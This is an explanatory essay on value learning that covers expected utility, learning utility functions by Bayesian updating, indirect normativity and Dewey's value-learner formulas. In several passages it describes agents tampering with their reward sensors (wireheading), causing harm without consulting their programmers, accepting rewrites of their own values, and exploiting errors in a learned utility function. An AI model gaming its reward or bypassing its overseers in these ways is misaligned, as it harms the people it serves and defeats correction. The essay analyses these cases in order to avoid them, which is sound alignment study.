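# Value learning by maximising expected human utility: formal procedures for an informal target

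## What is being asked of a machine that maximises expected human utility?

Value learning is a proposal for giving a powerful AI system goals that suit the people it affects. The system would estimate from evidence how good different outcomes are by human values, called their human utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility, rather than follow a goal its designers wrote down in advance. LessWrong's *Value Learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, which argued against simply training an agent to collect rewards and proposed an agent that assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions.

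The proposal responds to the worry that a computer system does what its program makes it do, which may not be what its designers intended. Greater intelligence does not by itself close this gap. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this to how people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, a system could model its designers' intentions accurately and still pursue another goal, unless someone had built it to act on those intentions. Much therefore depends on exactly what the system maximises. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in a choice, provides the terms for specifying this.

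### Expected utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to whoever is choosing. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the outcome is. A utility function assigns each outcome a real number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

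EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The rule is to take the action with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most wants to stay dry without carrying anything, and least wants to get wet. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit these preferences.

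| | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying an umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

She should take the umbrella under U and leave it under U′, although both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order. Leaving the umbrella is a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome. Taking it guarantees that she is dry but encumbered, which is better than the gamble on U, where it is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, but worse on U′, where it is only a third of the way up. A machine given only a person's ranking of outcomes could not make even this choice for her.

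### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure the gaps between a person's ranked options by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays as an example. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75; if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

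The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the exact conditions under which this kind of measurement works for all of a person's preferences at once. She must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), and if she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she must like C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome that lies between two others, some gamble on those two must be just as good to her (continuity). If she likes B at least as much as A, mixing both with the same chance of some third thing must not reverse the order (independence). Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

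The theorem leaves open which function that is. Arbital's *Utility function* notes that nothing in the theory requires chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla. An agent with consistent preferences for a ruined world would also satisfy the four conditions, and the theorem gives no ground for calling its utility function good. Nor does the theorem provide a common scale for comparing utility between people. Two travellers may agree on every choice among holidays and lotteries even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

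Being describable by a utility function is also different from having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who argue that anyone who can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as doing something else, with a different and less orderly set of beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a separate doubt about whether real people's preferences are consistent enough for the theorem to apply. At most, a utility function summarises a person's preferences, whereas it is a working part of the proposed machine. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), assumes a system with an explicit utility function that it maximises, whether designers write the function by hand or the system learns it from data.

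### Updating on evidence

Learning such a function from data takes a rule for changing probabilities when evidence comes in. The standard one is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

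The hypotheses can themselves be utility functions. Suppose a machine is to pack for the walker and does not know whether U or U′ describes her. It starts with a probability of 0.3 for U′. It then sees her leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0.6, which is the better choice under U′ and the worse one under U. If she makes the better choice nine times in ten, the new probability of U′ is

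(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The change in probability depends largely on the "nine times in ten" figure. This figure is an observation model, an assumed link between what a person values and what the machine sees her do, and the observation alone does not establish it. If the designers had assumed that she forgets her umbrella half the time whatever her utilities, the same observation would have left the probability at 0.3.

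In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply Bayes' rule to utility functions with a much stricter observation model. Their agent receives a number and treats it as the exact utility of the current state. It therefore rules out every candidate utility function that assigns that state a different number, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining candidates so that they sum to one.

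### What people want, what is good for them, and what the machine maximises

So far "utility" has meant what a person prefers. Many writers instead use the word for her welfare, which can differ from what she prefers. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, reserves it for whatever motivates an agent, which may include bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror or love. In this sense, a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children is acting on her utilities, even though she reduces her own welfare. Schwarz's harder case is a person whose abusive partner manipulates her into degrading herself. Her actions may closely fit her desires, above all her desire to please her partner, but they are still bad for her. A machine instructed to maximise her utility would help her degrade herself if "utility" meant what motivates her, and would try to prevent it if the word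 meant her welfare.

According to Broome's *Lessons from economics*, economists have conflated the two senses in a subtler way. Expected utility theory defines a person's utility as whatever her choices among gambles maximise on average. Someone who also takes that number to measure how well off she is must accept that one hour of a good thing for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible, since the certain hour may well be better. Kenneth Arrow had seen the problem by 1951. If we square von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and call the result "utility", the same person maximises the expected square root of her utility. Her choices are the same under either description, so we cannot tell from them which scale measures her good.

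Broome allows that there is a better argument for the identification, drawing on the work of the economist John Harsanyi, but the identification still needs an argument. A machine that inferred utilities from the gambles people accept would measure a mixture of how much they value the prizes and how they feel about risk.

The machine's own utility function is different again, because its designers stipulate it. A company's board, Schwarz notes, might similarly ask which decision best promotes shareholder value, but the utility function in that calculation need not match the desires of anyone on the board. A machine can maximise any function its designers install, whether or not the function tracks anything people want or anything that is good for them. The designers of a value learner try to make this function agree with human utility.

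Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and maximising it does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the value of a state of affairs is the sum of people's wellbeing. Arbital warns against confusing the two because of their similar names. The utility function could give weight to freedom, fairness or kept promises as easily as to wellbeing.

### Reward and utility

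Many AI systems learn from reward, which is a different kind of number from utility. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* defines a reinforcement learning agent as one that observes the state of its environment, receives rewards, and has to work out how to accumulate as much reward as it can. The reward is a signal sent to the agent, typically by software that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as converting some information about the state into a real number. Utility is assigned to the outcome itself, whether or not the agent receives a signal about it.

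Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with a chess program. A reward agent weighs each possible reward by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A utility agent weighs each possible state of the world by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility, without using the reward signal. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1 in both reward and utility. The program can play on with a 70% chance of winning, or tamper with its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1 while the game is lost. Playing on has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for either agent. Tampering is worth 1 to the reward agent, which therefore tampers, and −1 to the utility agent, which therefore plays on.

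Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference between reward agents and utility agents with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give its user the most pleasant delusions but leave them useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, while a utility agent would not.

The distinction bears on how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, describes the human judgements as an indirect metric for the target reward. A value learner would use the same judgements as evidence about how good the answers are, and would aim for good answers rather than high scores.

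### Formal and informal targets

Reward is convenient because a person can give it in proportion to how satisfied she is, without defining anything. A utility agent needs the utility function itself, and Everitt and Hutter see two obstacles to writing one by hand. First, the task may involve a vague, high-level idea, such as their example of making humans happy. Second, the function has to take the machine's internal description of the world as its input, and in a neural network that description may be opaque to the designers.

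The chess program faces neither obstacle, because its target is formal. A target is formal if a program could in principle compute it or a proof could settle its value. The rules of chess fix which positions are checkmate, and a short program can check any position against them. A target can be formal even if computing it is impractical. For example, a few lines of code define the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100, although no computer could finish running them. Shah treats defining the behaviour people want from an AI system and computing that behaviour as separate problems. For the first, he allows infinite computing power and any number of questions to a human being.

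Human utility is like the concept of a cat, which people can apply with little trouble but cannot define. They can often say that one outcome is better than another, give reasons, and change their minds, but there is no program whose output they would accept as settling a disagreement, and no set of axioms that would prove one side right.

Machine learning can produce a formal stand-in for human utility. A neural network that scores descriptions of outcomes for human happiness is a program, so its score is fully formal. Whether the score is correct remains an informal question, even for the people who supplied the training examples.

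The proposal is to build an agent that estimates human utility from evidence and takes the action with the highest expected value. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 21* (2015), compares such a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend without yet knowing what she needs. The goal is defined only indirectly, but the helper can act on it by following a best guess while continuing to find out more. The helper already knows what it is for a friend to need something, whereas a machine has to get the equivalent from its designers. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison of agents, the designer of a utility agent must specify the utility function, while the designer of a value learner must specify how probable each utility function is given what the agent observes. Both specifications must be formal, because the agent can calculate only with a formal target or a formal rule for getting from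 evidence to one, but the designers have only an informal idea of what they are asking for.

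## Why learn human utility from examples instead of writing it down?

To give the agent a formal target, its designers could think hard and write a definition of human utility. The case for having the agent learn the target instead runs as follows:

1. People recognise cats reliably, but nobody can state the rule they use in a form that a program could apply.
2. When programmers write rules for such a concept by hand, the rules fail on odd cases.
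3. Programs that learn from examples labelled by people apply the same concept well.
4. Human utility is an informal concept of this kind, or is built from such concepts, for instance pain, fairness and friendship.
5. Designers will therefore do better to have a machine learn human utility than to write it down.

This is an argument by analogy. Its force depends on how closely human utility resembles the concepts that machines have already learned.

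### Concepts without definitions

The idea that a word can be useful without a definition goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asked his readers to look for something that all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose, and patience needs only one player. He found overlapping similarities but no feature common to all games. He called this family resemblance, because the members of a family may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without all having any one of these.

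The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They asked people to list the attributes of items in everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, and found few or no attributes that applied to everything in a category. The items that people rated as the best examples, or prototypes, shared the most attributes with the rest. A chair, for instance, is a better example of furniture than a telephone.

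Ratings like these do not prove that a concept has no definition. *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) found that people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they all know the exact definition of "odd number". A zoologist could define cats by their descent, but that definition would not help anyone sort photographs, and people could tell cats from dogs long before they knew about descent. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people cannot state the rule they use, and the long record of failed definitions is better evidence for that than the ratings are.

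Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) treats human values as a special case of the general difficulty of defining concepts. Sotala writes that very few concepts can be captured in a brief English sentence or a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, so AI researchers should not be surprised that short definitions of happiness fail.

There is also direct evidence that people know little about how they evaluate things. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reviewed the psychology and concluded that people cannot write down their own values accurately. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they preferred. The researchers then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it.

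### Hand-written rules and learned ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates how rules fail with an imaginary Outcome Pump, a device that steers events towards any future its user describes. The user wants his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building, which throws her clear. He adds a rule against futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, and she instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule excludes only the failures its author has thought of. Soares makes the same point with the example of a machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

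Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected that such stories are unrealistic because a machine that took "make people happy" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would ignore so much context that it would have failed far simpler tests earlier. Sotala came to agree. But Loosemore's machine passes the simple tests by drawing on much contextual knowledge that nobody wrote into its instructions, so his objection does not help anyone who wants to write the rules by hand.

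The advantage of learning over hand-written rules is easiest to see in tasks where answers can be checked. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of translation. Expert linguists wrote rules for translating between languages, but there were too many special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better. He suggests that learning will also work better than hand-written rules for human values.

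Programs became much better at telling cats from dogs after 2007. That year, researchers at Microsoft proposed Asirra, a test for keeping automated programs off websites, in which visitors picked out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time. The designers expected programs to pass no more than once in 54,000 attempts, barring a major advance in machine vision. A year later, the computer scientist Philippe Golle built a program that told the two animals apart 82.7% of the time, enough to pass about one attempt in ten. In a public contest on Asirra's photographs that ended in 2014, the winning neural network was right 98.9% of the time, enough to pass almost nine attempts in ten.

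Both programs learned from labelled photographs. The main difference is that Golle chose the colour and texture features for his program, whereas the network learned its own. So the comparison shows the gain from learning the features as well, not the gain from using learning instead of a written definition. The same pattern has recurred across AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts that by around 2020 many researchers had accepted what Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with enormous amounts of data and computing power outperform details crafted by hand.

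A program can still score well for the wrong reason. Melanie Mitchell's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, describes a researcher who investigated an image classifier with suspiciously good results. The program sorted the images by how long each file took to open rather than by their content, which worked because the classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times.

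### Can a machine learn moral concepts?

Mitchell doubted that success with simpler concepts would carry over to ethical ones. She wrote that kindness and good behaviour are much more complex and context-dependent than anything machines had learned from watching people. People surely want an AI system to be truthful, but protecting someone's privacy or safety sometimes matters more, and nobody can list all the exceptions.

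Language models have since provided some evidence on this. They learn from vast amounts of text, much of it about what people approve of and condemn. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate how moral or immoral 464 scenarios were. Although nobody had written a definition of wrongness for GPT-3.5, its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

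*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives a less flattering picture. It compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would lead to a better result, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced these biases to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, which suggests that the models may have learned more about human judgement than their answers showed.

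Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 result more directly in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They made small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed the meaning. People's ratings and the models' ratings then diverged notably, even for a model that other researchers had trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. A model's ratings can therefore correlate highly with people's on familiar scenarios even if it has learned something other than the concept people use. The models in all three studies are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from their particular mistakes, but testing with reworded cases remains a good method.

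It seems that machines can learn a good deal about moral concepts from examples, but learning human utility requires more. Ratings of how wrong acts are, like the walker's ranking of outcomes, do not determine which gambles a person would accept. If utility is built from pain, fairness and friendship, a machine that recognised all three perfectly would still have to learn how much of one to give up for another.

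### From an informal concept to a formal guarantee

A program that has learned a concept comes with no proof that it learned the concept correctly. Abram Demski's *Formalizing the Informal* (2024) describes research that began from this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked for years on what it calls agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Demski writes that, on one view of this work, MIRI thought the biggest problem in AI safety was that human preferences are informal while people need formal guarantees about them, and set out to build a "formal-informal bridge".

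This fits the institute's stated aims. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct its design. Demski asks a more basic question. If ordinary probability theory applies to fully formal statements, how should it change to cover less formal ones?

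Engineers can build a program that recognises cats without a formal guarantee because they have a statistical one. They hold back some labelled photographs, check how many the program gets right, and expect about the same accuracy on new photographs of the same sort. This check relies on the held-back labels being right and on the program's later use resembling the test, and engineers can't take either for granted when the program is learning human utility.

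### Where utility is unlike cats

Asirra used more than three million photographs from Petfinder, a pet adoption website, where shelter staff had already recorded each animal's species, so nobody had to be paid to label cats. The staff had the animal in front of them and seldom got it wrong. Someone labelling outcomes for human utility may have to judge a whole future that nobody has lived through, with only a description to go on.

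The labels are also less reliable. The men who defended a choice they had not made would presumably have given the same reasons on a questionnaire. Hibbard adds that quick intuitive evaluations may differ from those people reach after slow thought, and that recent experience can shift both. More data tends to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that most people share, and a program trained on the labels will learn those shared mistakes along with the concept.

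Disagreement about ethics is a further difficulty. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post on the proposals discussed below, gives dog breeds as an example of something people can identify without being able to explain how. The post calls ethics "the next level of this issue", because people do not even agree that they know how to act ethically. An engineer who finds two labels for one dog can ask a breeder, but there is no equivalent person to ask about the value of a future.

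Sotala grants that machines may learn complex human concepts fairly easily, but he still thinks values are harder to learn than most concepts, for reasons that have little to do with complexity. People may rely on something inborn, such as empathy, when they extend their values to new cases. He once spoke to someone with almost no emotional empathy who had believed until a rather late age that crying was a social strategy for winning sympathy, though this person was socially successful and even charismatic. Human values may also depend on human needs. For example, an appetite for meat can slow people's acceptance of animal rights. A machine that does not eat would lack that appetite, so it could start from the same values as people and move away from them. Children learn what is fair from a few muddled examples, but they have both the empathy and the needs.

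The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the opposite. He thinks a system will very probably go on to act on human values if people consistently teach it those values in real situations while its intelligence grows to a human level. Sotala does not claim to refute this, and he thinks the problem is difficult but solvable. But his examples weaken the analogy by showing how a learner could agree with people on every case it has met and still have learned a different concept.

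An occasional mistake also does less harm in a cat classifier than it would in a value learner. The classifier only labels photographs that someone else has chosen, whereas a maximising agent searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a learned utility function badly overrates one plan in a million. A person who consults it about a hundred plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting such a plan. An agent that searches a hundred million plans will find about a hundred, and will carry one out if the error makes it score higher than every good plan.

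Powerful searches can find solutions that their designers never considered. *MIRI's Approach* describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One solution left out the capacitors that human designers regard as essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

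Because of these differences, the success of learning to recognise cats from examples is weak evidence that a learned utility function would be safe to maximise. The differences are not a reason to prefer hand-written rules, because the search would exploit mistakes in a written definition just as readily, and people have no better access to their values when they write rules than when they label examples.

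### Definitions that point to human judgement

A written definition of human utility could refer to whatever people would judge to be good in suitable conditions, without describing what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity, and the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as those a rational agent would have under idealised conditions. Indirect normativity is the most serious rival to learning from examples. If it worked, it would define the target exactly even though nobody knew what the target was.

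*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he wants the box with the diamond. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one missing fact to a person's whole outlook. He proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, had grown closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together rather than alone. It should act only where the resulting wishes of humankind agree well enough.

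Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and confused one of 60%. Preventing something should require less agreement than bringing something about. If the AI's predictions of what people would want become too unreliable, it should consult a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

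Yudkowsky defines a process for reaching goals rather than a utility function, and he leaves its central step unspecified. The AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He points out that one could give the same name to a program that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition precise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did not think his version an adequate solution. He offered it as the first exact specification he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. In a reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, he separates its two main ideas, which in outline are:

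H = the simplest model consistent with a person's recorded inputs and outputs

U = the utility function that H settles on after reflecting in a favourable environment

In *Superintelligence 21*, the environment gives the virtual person a large amount of computing power and lets him make copies of himself to help with the work. Both lines are formal once the designers have fixed the recordings, the measure of simplicity and the environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. The hope is that a capable AI could estimate U without running the whole simulation.

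The same post objects that the ethical questions have only changed form. Somebody must choose which person to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how many simulated years. They must also decide whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes the post's author less charitable and less clear-headed, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. Each choice could change U, and people have far weaker intuitions about how long a simulation should run than about right and wrong.

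A related reason to doubt that U could define human utility is that we can say in advance how the process might go wrong. For instance, centuries of isolation might distort the simulated person's values. Anyone who would call that a failure is judging U by a standard other than U.

Christiano also proposed a less demanding version. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, which comes from his blog, defines the utility of an action, rather than a world, as how good he would judge the action to be after idealised reflection. Actions are "close to home", whereas whole worlds are vast and may be very strange. The person reflecting would need to understand an action's consequences only as well as the AI does, because consequences the AI cannot foresee would not affect its choice.

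Hibbard combines a pointer with learning. He starts from a circular problem: learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but such an AI is unsafe without those values. In the first stage of his solution, a system builds a model of the world, including people, but takes no actions. Its data come from many separate assistants, each of which talks to only one person so that none learns enough about society as a whole to be dangerous. In the second stage, another system acts, and it evaluates a possible future by running the model forward and asking each modelled person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1.

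The model's predictions are uncertain, so Hibbard averages over the ways in which modelled person d might reply:

u(d) = Σ P(z) × w(z) / Σ P(z)

Here z ranges over the continuations of the simulation in which d answers within a time limit, P(z) is the probability of each continuation, and w(z) is the number d gives in it. Suppose d says 0.8 with probability 0.6, says 0.3 with probability 0.2, and fails to answer in time with probability 0.2. Then u(d) = (0.48 + 0.06) / 0.8 = 0.675. The system averages u(d) over everyone, with modelled parents answering for young children. An agent could raise the scores by altering the people who give them, so Hibbard later changes the procedure to have people judge the future as they would have at the outset.

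This differs from asking people to write down their values, because the modelled people react to huge numbers of specific cases that the real people would never have thought of. In effect, Hibbard accepts the argument from cats, but has the machine learn how people judge instead of learning utility directly, and defines utility in terms of their judgements.

### Finding the human

Each of these definitions needs a formal way to pick out a human being. Yudkowsky's AI works from a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind, so it needs a way to identify which objects in the world are human brains. Christiano's definition needs recordings of a person and a boundary that determines which signals are the person's inputs and outputs. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the simplest model that fits the recordings may include the recording equipment as well as the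 person.

Some critics worried that minds are too fragile to specify this way, because a slightly wrong simulation would behave quite differently from the person. Christiano replies in *What is paul-boxing?* that if small errors produce bad predictions, observations of the person will quickly rule out the wrong models. This is a good answer for situations like the recorded ones, but it is less reassuring about how a model would behave over centuries of reflection in an environment no human has experienced.

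In Hibbard's proposal, the designers supply an explicit list of people. The acting system reaches each person through conversation, so the designers need not understand how the learned model represents anyone. But the system must still treat the reply as that person's answer, which it can do only if the first stage has learned an accurate model of that person. The list is also finite, so whoever compiles it must decide whom to include.

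A comment on Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that data about humans is a less simple pointer to everything they value than it appears, because it is hard to say what "the human" is. Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and a machine that looks inside the brain needs a rule for interpreting what it finds. According to the comment, no objective facts that a machine could simply learn would settle these questions, so the designers have to specify the answers, with the same risk of error as in specifying values directly.

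"Human being" is itself an informal concept with difficult cases, such as embryos or a future digital copy of somebody's brain. Christiano's reply in *What is paul-boxing?* suggests that designers should use whatever rough description of people they have to tell the machine to do what people want and to ask them when the time comes, instead of trying to specify values through an exact description of a mind. It is much easier to describe people well enough to find the right ones than to reproduce their judgement. The machine would still have to choose its actions before it had most of their answers.

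## How can an agent act on a utility function it does not yet know?

An agent can act by averaging over a pool of candidate utility functions, as Dewey (2011) proposes in *Learning What to Value*. If it had to know human utility exactly before acting, it would never act. Dewey's value learner differs from a reward-seeking agent by two changes to a formula.

### Three agents

At each step, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The record of all its actions and observations is its interaction history. Let k be the present step and m the last step the agent plans for. Let h be a complete history up to step m, and let P(h | past, a) be the probability of h given the history so far and the agent's taking action a now. This probability covers the agent's own later actions as well as its observations. Each agent takes the action with the highest score, and the outer sum runs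 over every possible h. In slightly simplified notation, the scores are:

Reinforcement learner: score(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × (r_k + … + r_m)

Observation-utility maximiser: score(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Value learner: score(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The reinforcement learner receives a reward as part of each observation, and r_k to r_m are the rewards from now until the last step. Like the reward agent in the chess example, it would tamper with its sensor if that increased the sum of these rewards.

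The observation-utility maximiser has a fixed utility function U that assigns a number to the whole history. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considers this approach strictly safer than using rewards but also strictly harder, because the designers must specify U in advance.

The value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single one. The inner sum runs over this pool, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function given everything in h. If the pool contains only one function, the value learner is the same as the observation-utility maximiser.

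The best-known agent of the first kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains, AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program and gives a program of length L the prior weight 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. No computer can run AIXI. It defines ideal behaviour, and the three formulas are best read the same way.

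### The sandwich drone

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's paper, gives the example of a drone bringing its owner a sandwich. The drone does not know whether she is at work or at home, so it has two candidate utility functions, one that values delivery to her workplace and one that values delivery to her home.

Suppose the probability that she is at work is 0.7 and the probability that she is at home is 0.3. Delivery to the right place is worth 10 and delivery to the wrong place 0. The drone can also ask her where she is, which costs 1, and she always answers correctly. The scores are:

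Deliver to work: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deliver home: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

Ask first: 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9

The drone asks its owner because her answer may change where it goes, though nobody programmed it to consult her. Her answer is worth up to 3 points to it. If it were already 95% sure that she was at work, it would fly straight there without asking, because that would score 9.5 on average and asking would score 9. It would also gain nothing by asking if her answers were right only 80% of the time, since following them would score 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, the same as not asking.

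According to the post itself, value learning is needlessly indirect here. A drone whose single goal is to get the sandwich to its owner, with ordinary uncertainty about where she is, would behave the same way. The method is meant for cases where the designers cannot state the single goal.

### Judging an action by later beliefs

The value learner's formula contains P(U | h), and h includes any answer the owner gives. The drone therefore judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. Suppose its designers had made it use its present probabilities throughout. It would then work out the score for asking as follows:

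She says "work" (probability 0.7) and it flies to work: 7 − 1 = 6

She says "home" (probability 0.3) and it flies home: 3 − 1 = 2

Ask first: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

This is less than the 7 for flying straight to work, so the drone would not ask. Even with no penalty for asking, the score would rise only to 5.8. The calculation wrongly values the flight home at 3, as if there were still a 70% chance that she was at work, but the drone would fly home only after learning that she was at home.

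*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that a seemingly unimportant change to the formula is enough to cause this mistake. In its example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that cake is good and that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it judges by its present values, asking its programmer scores 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. *Cake, or death!* works through the same case using the values the agent will have later, which raises the score for asking to 2, so the agent asks.

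Judging by later values sounds dangerous, because an agent might look forward to having values that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch examines agents whose utility function is stored in rewritable memory. They face the Simpleton Gambit, a deal that gives an agent maximal utility for ever but turns it into a simpleton that always takes the same action. An agent that judges everything by its final utility function accepts the deal, while one that judges by its present function may prepare for opportunities that its later self will not take. Heinisch prefers a compromise in which the agent adds up the utility of each step, measured by the function it has at that step, but concedes in the comments that this agent would sometimes accept the gambit too.

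*Value learners & wireheading* replies that Dewey's agent does not change its values in this physical way. Its designers fix P(U | h) in advance, and rewriting the agent's memory affects the score only if the designers have made that event count as evidence. If someone offers to reprogram the drone to be satisfied with delivery anywhere, the drone does not score that future any higher, because the reprogramming would reveal nothing about where the owner is. This is a good reply as long as the drone's later beliefs are better informed and not merely different. That condition may fail if the drone can influence the evidence, for example by pressing its owner for a convenient answer.

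### What the designers must supply

The same post objects that the pool of functions adds nothing mathematically. The bracket in the value learner's formula gives one number for each history, so we can define

V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

and V is itself a fixed utility function. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with V as its function. For the drone, V assigns 9 to asking and then delivering to the right place, and 7 to delivering to work without asking.

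The objection is correct, but it does not make the proposal pointless. Designers could not write down V for every possible history, but they might be able to describe a pool of candidate utility functions and say what would count for or against each one. *Learning What to Value* claims only that a value learner can learn an unknown utility function if its designers provide an idea of what constitutes evidence about it. How well the agent behaves then depends on what they provide.

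The pool must contain a function good enough to act on. If the owner is at the gym and the drone's pool covers only work and home, no answer will send the drone to the gym. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a function that is missing from the pool or has a prior probability of zero. A broader pool reduces this risk but makes the prior more important, because more functions will fit the same evidence. *Superintelligence 21* lists how to choose the prior and the functions it should cover among its topics for further research.

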